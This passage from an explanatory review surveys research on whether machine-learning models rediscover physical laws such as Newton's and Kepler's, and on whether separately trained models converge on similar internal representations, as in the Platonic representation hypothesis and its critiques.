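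Cranmer and colleagues then used Eureqa to find formulas for the separate parts, which takes much less computation than searching for one formula for the whole system. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion candidates instead of a billion billion combinations. They recovered known force laws this way and found a new formula that predicts how concentrated a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. The formula worked better on unfamiliar data than the network they had extracted it from. It is new and people can read it, although it uses quantities that people had already defined.

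Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the approach to real orbits. They used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), and in place of the masses they gave the network one adjustable number per body. After training, they used symbolic regression to test more than 100 million formulas against the edge function. Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. The adjustable numbers matched the true masses with an average error of about 9 per cent, which fell to 1.6 per cent when the researchers replaced the edge function with Newton's formula and refitted the masses.

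The two projects built in different amounts of physics.

| Assumption | Cranmer and colleagues | Lemos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The objects and their positions | Supplied | Supplied |
| Acceleration is the quantity to predict | Built in | Built in |
| Objects interact in pairs, by one rule, and the effects add up | Built in | Built in |
| Acceleration is net force divided by mass (Newton's second law) | Left to the network | Built in |
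| Forces are equal and opposite (Newton's third law) | Left to the network | Built in |
| Only relative positions matter | Left to the network | Built in |
| Direction in space makes no difference | Left to the network | Encouraged by randomly rotating the data |
| A force has one component per dimension | Built in or encouraged by a penalty | Built in |
| Masses | Supplied | Learned, as one constant per body |
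| Short formulas are better | Built in | Built in |

Lemos and colleagues also used spherical coordinates and logarithmic scales, which made it easier to learn forces of very different sizes. They acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only with such assumptions, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some. Their network had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, but they built in the assumption that a force exists. According to work summarised in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), standard transformers without such a design can predict motion accurately yet fail to learn the forces.

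The errors in the masses were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Saturn's moon Phoebe. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it shows up in the data only through the body's pull on its neighbours. Training a system to predict does not push it towards a human quantity that makes no difference to its predictions.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

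A network with more freedom than a graph network might learn a different theory each time it is trained. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* by training up to 1,000 copies of a network called MASS. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters.

For each physical system, MASS learns a function *S* that turns position *x* and velocity *v* into a single number, as a formula for energy does. A fixed layer then computes the derivatives of *S* and uses them to build candidate terms. Each term is one of four quantities (*x*, *v* and the first derivatives *S*ₓ and *S*ᵥ) multiplied by zero, one or two of six factors (the three second derivatives and their inverses), which gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms. A final layer, the same for every system, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms.

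Two textbook theories fit this format. In the Hamiltonian version, *S* is kinetic plus potential energy, and the acceleration is −*S*ₓ. In the Lagrangian version, *S* is kinetic minus potential energy, and the acceleration is (*S*ₓ − *S*ₓᵥ*v*)/*S*ᵥᵥ. For the frictionless oscillator, the Hamiltonian *S* is (*v*² + *x*²)/2 and the Lagrangian *S* is (*v*² − *x*²)/2. Both give the correct acceleration, −*x*.

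A network trained on the oscillator alone predicted its motion well, but it spread 99 per cent of its weight over about 42 terms when one would have been enough. The terms fell into three groups, based on *x*, *v* and *S*ₓ, and most were strongly correlated, so they did not amount to 42 different theories. For example, if *S* contains nothing higher than squares and products, its second derivatives are constants, so a term such as *S*ₓₓ*x* is just *x* times a number.

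More varied experience reduced this redundancy. Fu and colleagues followed one network as they added a pendulum, a gravitational system and an oscillator that obeys special relativity. The number of important terms fell from 20 to 6 for the original oscillator, from 12 to 7 for the pendulum and from 10 to 5 for gravity. By the end, the network used nearly the same six or seven terms for all four systems. This supports part of the case for convergence, since a learner that must explain many systems with one set of terms has fewer sets to choose from.

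The outcome still depended on the seed. One network failed at the pendulum, another at gravity and a third at the relativistic oscillator, although each had handled the earlier systems. A fourth failed early but recovered when trained on harder systems. The order of training also mattered. Networks that began with the simple oscillator kept relying on terms based on *x*, while those that began with harder systems relied more on *S*ₓ and *v*. Two networks with the same final data could therefore end up with different theories, depending on what they learned first.

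Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. Across 50 seeds, the main pattern of activity in the 172 terms was usually highly correlated from one network to another. For the simpler systems, however, they found that this pattern was mostly the true acceleration. Every network is trained to output the acceleration, and the terms add up to that output, so the correlation may show little more than that the networks produce the same output. The functions varied more. Plots of *S* showed ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas, even for gravity, where the textbook energy function has a different shape.

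To classify the theories, Fu and colleagues fitted each *S* with a weighted sum of kinetic and potential energy. They counted it as Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs differed. More than 90 per cent of the networks trained on only the oscillator or the pendulum were Hamiltonian, but Lagrangian theories became more common as the researchers added gravity and the more complex systems. In a further test on the double pendulum, the Lagrangian formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation and the Hamiltonian for 73 per cent. For the relativistic oscillator, both accounted for more than 99.9 per cent, so the test hardly distinguished them.

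Fu and colleagues found no third description of mechanics among the 172 terms, but the design favoured the two they did find. Every network had to use a single function *S* and its derivatives, as both textbook theories do, and the 172 terms included those in the exact Lagrangian formula.

The choice of coordinates also favoured the Lagrangian. In Hamilton's equations, −*S*ₓ is the rate at which momentum changes. This equals the acceleration of a unit mass only if momentum is mass times velocity, which is not true in relativity. Because the data contained velocities, the Hamiltonian formula could not fit the relativistic systems accurately, while the Lagrangian one could. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the shift is therefore not very surprising. However, relativity does not explain why the shift began with gravity, where momentum and velocity still matched. Fu and colleagues propose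 letting the network learn its own coordinates, which would test whether it still prefers the Lagrangian when both theories can fit the data.

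## Whether models that predict motion learn Newton's laws

The designers of SciNet, the graph networks and MASS all chose a structure with physics in mind. A standard transformer has no such structure and learns to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word in a sentence or the next position of a planet. Planetary motion is a useful test for it because people have two successful theories of the same data, and a model could predict orbits with either or neither. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and used the same law to explain falling objects and the tides.

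### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They ignored the planets' very small pull on one another and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, the basic unit a transformer reads.

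A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 20 billion of these tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position on solar systems that were not in the training data. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what lay behind this accuracy. A few examples never determine a general rule, so the rule a learner chooses reveals which distinctions it treats as important. The researchers fine-tune the trained model (continue its training) on a small new task and examine its answers to new cases. They repeat this with many tasks that all depend on the same underlying state.

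Their simplest example is an agent that moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position. The researchers randomly label each position 0 or 1 and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. If the model generalises by position, it should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

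Results from the board game Othello suggest what the models were doing instead. They tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Predicting the next move requires knowing only which moves the board allows.

An ordinary probe cannot reveal this because, as *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes, a linear probe measures what a fixed readout can decode, not what a model uses. The inductive bias probe tests which quantities the model builds on when it learns something new. How the network stores the five positions also does not matter, because the score depends only on which sequences the model treats as equivalent.

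The orbit version is less neutral. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose correct output was a weighted sum of a planet's relative position, its relative velocity and the two masses. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. But a network can learn a weighted sum of these variables most easily if it stores them directly. A network that stored the same information in scrambled form, like *a* and *b* for the oscillator, would probably need more than 100 examples. The poor result could therefore be partly due to the transformer using unfamiliar coordinates.

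### Five samples, five formulas

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1 per cent of the force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ the star's mass and *r* the distance between them. But symbolic regression gave a different formula for each of five random samples.

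| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

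The safer conclusion from the table is that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other simple rule that the search could find. It does not follow that the transformer contained five laws of gravity, since all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model. A search for a short formula always returns one, and if none fits well, small differences between samples can change which formula ranks first.

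The comparison was also uneven because the simple model received *m*₁ directly, while the transformer had only the positions. These stars were too heavy to move noticeably, so the positions contained almost no information about *m*₁, as with the mass of Saturn's moon Phoebe. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding two labelled points from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data, since only the distance changes within an orbit. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. This time the formula was *m*₁/exp(*r*), which weakens with distance but is still wrong. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem because the researchers scaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1.

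Three language models from 2025 did poorly on a smaller version of the task. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Their training data included plenty of text about Newton's law, but that did not ensure that they applied it to unlabelled numbers. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Ellipses instead of forces

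Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but a transformer starts with unrelated random numbers for each and has to learn from the data that they are close together. Liu and colleagues tested the transformer that Vafa's team had released, using linear probes to predict a coordinate from the numbers stored for each token. The best probe accounted for 86 per cent of the coordinate's variation. Over a range of 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

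Liu and colleagues argue that a model with such a poor map cannot work out distances reliably, let alone forces, though they acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form. Their claim is probably too strong. Each bin still has its own set of numbers, so the tokens lose only the exact position within a bin, and later layers can rearrange the remaining information. Otherwise the transformer could hardly have predicted positions so well.

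In smaller experiments on sine waves, they found that more data improved the map and more bins made it worse. Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map as good. They then supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. At first, small errors built up as the transformer worked from its own predictions, and simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training inputs forced the transformer to correct such errors. With the best settings, this version predicted better than the token version at every amount of data they tried.

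It still did not encode forces precisely. That changed only when Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of past positions available to the transformer, from 100 to two. Two is the number that Newton's mechanics needs. If Δ*t* is a short time step, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1, in units where the Sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. The time step is 0.2. The planet is now at *x* = 1 and was at *x* = 0.980 one step ago. A straight line would take it to 1.020. The Sun's pull subtracts 0.040, which gives 0.980, correct to three decimal places.

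The table shows how well linear probes could read each theory's quantities from the two transformers, as a share of the variation explained (R²). For the ellipse, these quantities are the lengths of its two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the Sun and shows how elongated the orbit is.

| Past positions available | Newton's force | Kepler's ellipse | Prediction error |
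|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

The more accurate model was therefore the less Newtonian one, which counts against the expectation that better prediction leads a learner towards the deeper theory. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors than a force calculated from two. Newton's law needs very little memory, and it still works when a third body disturbs the orbit and the path is no longer an ellipse. This task rewarded neither advantage, because the transformer had 100 positions available and its training data contained no third body. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but their results do not establish this.

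Yet the accurate model encoded the quantities that Kepler used, although nobody had told it about ellipses, and the probes found nothing alien in it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a different system, which was restricted to fitting planetary observations with Kepler's type of orbit, and notes that this restriction arguably supplied some of Kepler's insight in advance. In *JEPA-Anything*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their general-purpose prediction model contained internal oscillations whose frequency varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. This is weaker evidence about concepts, because any model that predicts an orbit well has to repeat it at the right rate.

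The result about the force calls for similar caution. A network given only two positions has little left to work out except the acceleration, so an accurate one was bound to represent it in some form. The star's mass was also the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Two positions a known time apart normally determine the whole ellipse as well, so both transformers had the information for both theories. The scores show which quantities each one stored in a simpler form.

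Linear probes also detect only the quantities that researchers test for. Liu and colleagues tested for the ellipse's axes because Kepler had described them, and they acknowledge that their method requires knowing the target in advance. A model could encode a useful quantity that no astronomer has named without changing any of these scores. The results also don't show whether the two-position transformer would pass Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe, because that probe tests which quantities a model relies on when learning a new task, while Liu and colleagues tested which ones could be read from it.

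Small design choices seem to matter a great deal. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts generic sequence models with graph networks like the one Lemos and colleagues used, and concludes that models can make equivalent predictions through different mechanisms.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

The inductive bias probe also has a weakness, because fine-tuning changes the model being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* proposes an alternative called PhyIP (Non-Invasive Physical Probe), which keeps the trained model frozen and fits a single linear probe for all time steps. The researchers repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tested it on 50 sets of orbits whose settings, such as the star's mass, lay outside the range of the training data.

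| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mostly altered the deeper layers, where individual units became less correlated with speed and distance but stayed just as correlated with mass. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. In the frozen transformer, the force was hard to read linearly from the early layers and easiest to read near the end. This fits the idea that later layers can correct a poor map of the tokens.

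Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of an exploding star, every network the researchers tried predicted badly, and a probe on the best frozen network estimated the energy with an average error of 140 per cent. After fine-tuning, the error was 18 per cent, because the network had learned to estimate the energy during the test itself.

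These results weaken the claim that the orbit transformer contained nothing like a force, but they do not refute Vafa and colleagues. If a linear probe could read the force from the frozen transformer, fine-tuning could have succeeded by adjusting only the output. Instead, it found a solution that fitted the examples and failed elsewhere. An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others, so the force may have been readable without being what the model used to learn the new task.

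The evidence that PhyIP recovered Newton's law itself is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. Symbolic regression produced seven candidate formulas for the probe's output. The best-scoring one was 0.1/*r*² plus an extra sine term. Another was 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), which would make gravity grow stronger with distance. The probe did well on most of the real planets, but its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

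In a newer paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (November 2026) fine-tuned orbit transformers on just 25 force measurements per orbit and checked whether the predicted forces pointed the right way. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, a plain transformer averaged 0.34 and the best design averaged 0.54. The best design used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of each planet would change. The direction of the force does not depend on the masses, so missing masses cannot explain the low scores. Damage from fine-tuning still might explain them, and the researchers trained only one model of each design for this test.

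They also tried teaching a human concept directly, by training the transformer to report each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Over three training runs, the average squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14, although the plain version's error varied widely between runs. For a stricter comparison, they trained a transformer to report a quantity that is not conserved. The version with angular momentum beat it in only three of five runs, so it is not certain that the concept itself caused the improvement. Again, the most accurate model was not the most physically consistent. It let angular momentum drift further from its true constant value than a design with three times the error in position.

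### Physical quantities inside video models

Video models start from pixels rather than a human description such as a planet's coordinates, so they also have to pick out the objects. In an early study, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional mechanics. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), larger models still failed on motion outside the range of their training data, and imitated the nearest training example.

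Esmati and colleagues examined the internal activity of diffusion models rather than their output. These models produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers ran this process backwards from existing videos to obtain the activity that would have led to each one. A linear probe on this activity distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, with an average accuracy of 81 per cent for the best model. The same probe did no better than chance on the compressed video that the model receives as input. The internal activity contained this information even though the models' own videos sometimes break the same physical rules.

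*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) went beyond object permanence and tested three larger diffusion models for measurable physical quantities, using simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying balls. Linear probes could read speed, direction, total momentum and the strength of gravity from the models' activations. The gravity result is the most informative. No single frame reveals gravity's strength, and a linear probe could not recover it from the compressed video, so the models had to combine several frames to make it readable. The researchers also altered the activations along the direction their probe had found for rolling, and the ball in the generated video rolled the other way. This is evidence that the models use the information they encode, though only for rolling direction.

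A model can represent a physicist's variables without organising them as a physicist would. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined encoders, which turn a video into a representation without generating anything. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became readable only about a third of the way through, at the same depth where the ability to tell possible events from impossible ones appeared. Yet the activity that carried direction overlapped with the activity that separated possible from impossible events about as little as two random patterns would. If the encoders worked like the physics software in a computer game, one stored direction would serve both purposes.

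The encoders also spread direction across at least 40 independent components, whereas textbooks need only one angle. When the researchers changed one component, the direction read by the probe was still more than 80 degrees from their target. Changing all of them together brought it to within half a degree. Kneifl and colleagues found a more compact arrangement in their generators, where the most readable information lay in the 1 or 2 per cent of tokens around the moving object. Different models can therefore represent the same human quantity quite differently.

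Joseph and colleagues point out that the encoders' arrangement resembles the visual cortex of primates, where many neurons, each with its own preferred direction, jointly represent motion. The encoders may be closer to how people see a moving ball than to how they calculate its path.

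## Comparing the representations of many large models

To test whether two networks' representations converge, researchers give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities". Researchers cannot compare the representations number by number, because the tenth number in one has no particular connection with the tenth in the other, and the two lists may differ in length. Two video models, for example, can encode the same direction of motion quite differently.

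### Five elements and four models

Suppose four models each describe a chemical element with a single number. Model A places the unreactive gases at one end and the reactive metals at the other. Model B uses atomic mass. Models C and D are variations on A.

| Model | Helium | Neon | Argon | Sodium | Potassium | Neighbour overlap with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
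| B | 4.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 102 | 1 | 0.95 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.93 |

In A, helium and neon are each other's nearest neighbours, as are sodium and potassium, and argon's nearest neighbour is neon. In B, helium's nearest neighbour is also neon, but neon and sodium are each other's nearest neighbours, as are argon and potassium. Only helium, one of the five elements, has the same nearest neighbour in both models, which gives an overlap of 0.2. Random choices would match one time in four, because each element has four possible neighbours, so this score is no evidence of similarity.

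Researchers usually count how many of each item's *k* nearest neighbours two models share, divide by *k*, and average over all *n* items. The score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1). With five elements and *k* = 2, A and B score 0.5, which is also the score expected from two unrelated models. With *k* = 4, any two models score 1, because each element's four nearest neighbours are all the other elements.

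Neighbour overlap is a local measure, and it misses changes in distance. Model C widens the gap between the gases and the metals from 7 to 97, yet its overlap with A is perfect. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities. When each model represents an item with one number, CKA equals the square of the correlation between the two models' numbers. The change in C lowers the CKA score. Swapping neon and argon in D gives all three gases a new nearest neighbour but barely affects the score, because the large split between gases and metals dominates it.

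Both measures can also give a low score to models that contain the same information. For example, in ordinary coordinates, an oscillator state with position 0 and velocity 4 is much closer to the state with position 0 and velocity 4.1 than to the state with position 3 and velocity 4. In the scrambled coordinates *a* and *b*, the first of those two states is at a distance of 4.9 and the second is at a distance of 3, so the nearest neighbour changes.

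### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Studies from the mid-2010s onwards found that separately trained image models often had similar representations, and some found that stronger models were more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks learn about the reality that produces them.

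Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation, and so to reach the same one. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues proposed that this tendency grows with size, which would stop large networks from using their extra capacity on complicated alternatives.

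They also proved convergence for an idealised world. Imagine a learner that has to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. The best such learner gives two observations a similarity of

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

plus a constant. If red and orange occur together four times as often as chance would predict, for example, this is log 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that each picture or caption reveals exactly which event produced it. Pictures and captions then occur together with the same frequencies, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions end up with the same similarities.

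Real pictures and captions do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 image models by how well each performed on a range of new tasks. The strong models resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models had a higher neighbour overlap with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

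A smaller study estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compared these estimates with similarities learned from text. Both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. The match is striking for the text models, which had never received an image, although people wrote the text they learned from.

### Recalibrated scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is width, which is how many internal numbers each layer has. A formula in *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the CKA expected by chance. For two unrelated representations of 1,024 items, it is about 0.01 if each spreads its points over 10 directions and about 0.20 if each spreads them over 200. The neighbour overlap expected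 by chance with *k* = 10 is about 0.01 at any width.

The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the highest score each time. They then set zero at the score that unrelated pairs would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between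 them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The new zero depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction, though the family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They regard global convergence as an open question.

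Another of their results is a problem for both hypotheses. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing models. In the BLOOMZ family, clipping gave correlations between model size and similarity to image models, at the middle layers, of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. A simpler rescaling that kept the extreme values gave −1.00 and −0.92, so larger models were less similar to image models. Because this technical choice can reverse the trend in this family, the trend is weak evidence about the structure of the world.

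Untrained networks provide another check, because they have learned nothing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that networks with random parameters had higher CKA scores than trained ones. Much of the similarity it measured must therefore come from the networks' design. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure, on which untrained networks scored near zero, so design alone cannot explain the similarity that measure detects.

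### Larger samples

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. An image model and a language model could then find different but sensible matches, the first a car in the same pose and the second a caption about the same make of car.

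For one image model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. Much of the remaining overlap came from near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models with the same type of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collection. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable.

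Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change in scale, since ten neighbours out of millions cover a much smaller region than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues agree that the larger collection tests finer distinctions, but they argue that two models with the same representation would agree at every scale. Both accounts are consistent with the models sharing broad categories but arranging the items within them differently.

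Longer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words, but agreement between image and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It was then 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two image models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by a method that ranks all the distances.

They also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models continued to improve without becoming more similar to the image models. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the original trend partly continued.

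### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

The argument for the Platonic hypothesis applies to systems that perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues warned that special-purpose systems might not converge, because a shortcut can work better for a single task than a representation of reality does. Comparing scientific models is therefore a harder test of the hypothesis, and it is also more relevant to scientific concepts than comparing models on captioned photographs.

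*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some took the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input and predicted energies and forces. Others took molecules as strings of characters, or proteins as amino acid sequences or folded structures. A few were general language models. The researchers gave the models structures from five datasets and recorded each model's last layer before its output.

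The comparison used four measures: a version of neighbour overlap, a global comparison of distances, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe each representation, and information imbalance, which shows whether one representation contains information that another lacks. For small molecules, the local and global measures gave similar results.

String-based models and models of atomic positions had more similar representations than image and language models had. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the strings record which atoms are bonded, and that the molecules in this dataset were close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds largely determined the atoms' positions. The number of dimensions depended more on the dataset than on the model, and was about 5 for one set of small molecules and about 10 for a varied set of materials.

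Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model, UMA Medium. This fits the idea that better models converge, but shared training data could produce the same pattern. UMA had trained on the dataset used for the test, and other models trained on that dataset would tend to predict its energies well and to resemble UMA. Shared data does not as easily explain why the trend also appeared within families of models, where larger versions with the same training data were closer to UMA.

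MACE-OFF did not fit the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representation had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think this representation may not carry over to other kinds of molecule, since the model that the others resembled did much better than MACE-OFF on a broader test. Even so, MACE-OFF shows that a model with an unusual representation can predict well on one kind of matter.

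The researchers also compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Most of the models of atomic positions had been trained on materials, so large molecules were unfamiliar inputs.

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar large molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Varies between models | Poor for nearly all |
| Information in the weaker models | Differs from model to model | Nearly the same in all |
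| Agreement about near neighbours | Higher | Lower |
| Agreement by global measures | Lower | Higher |
| Models resemble each other most if they share | Training data | Architecture |

On familiar materials, two models with different architectures but the same training data had more similar representations than two with the same architecture but different data. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models had similar representations because they lacked the same important chemical information. High similarity can therefore mean that models all represent the same structure or that they all miss it, and only their accuracy distinguishes the two cases.

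A different method found less similarity between models. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tried to reconstruct one model's representation from another's, using four models that predict the energies of atomic structures. They scored the error from 0, a perfect reconstruction, to roughly 1, a complete failure. A single linear formula for all atoms had an average error of 0.66, and an error of that size leaves about 44 per cent of the variation unexplained. Separate formulas for each small region reduced the average error to 0.37, so some of the difference was only in the coordinates the models used to represent the same information.

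Chorna and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the training target hardly constrains the representation. In principle, a model could store the energy as the first number of its representation and fill the rest with unrelated details of the structure. Versions of one architecture trained on different datasets had an average error of only 0.31, which suggests that architecture matters more than Edamadaka and colleagues found. However, Chorna and colleagues examined individual atoms, while Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure, which removes much of the detail where models could differ.

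Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a result closer to convergence. Researchers used a set of reference atoms to map seven such models into a shared space, where the models arranged atoms in similar ways and preserved trends from the periodic table. Together, the three studies suggest that models of matter arrange chemistry in broadly similar ways, but that much of the detail depends on how each model was built and trained.

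### Shared data or a shared world

Even robust convergence would not show that models had found the structure of reality. Sceptics offer a simpler explanation for image and language models, which is that they converge on the human-scale world as people record it. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras to record the light that human eyes can see. Wikipedia, collections of web pages and the standard image datasets are samples of the same internet. A model that learns about cars from photographs and one that learns about them from text will therefore share a category that people had already put into both kinds of data. The networks also share inductive biases, such as a preference for simple and smooth solutions.

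Some evidence supports this explanation. Koepke and colleagues write that the broad agreement they found is to be expected given overlapping internet data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three language models of the same architectural type had higher CKA scores with one another than with a fourth of a different type, regardless of which organisation had trained them. Neighbour overlap did not separate the two types.

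A defender can answer that models with different kinds of input are similar even though their training data has little direct overlap. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* makes this argument but accepts that completely independent training data is unattainable at the scale of current models. Separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open problem.

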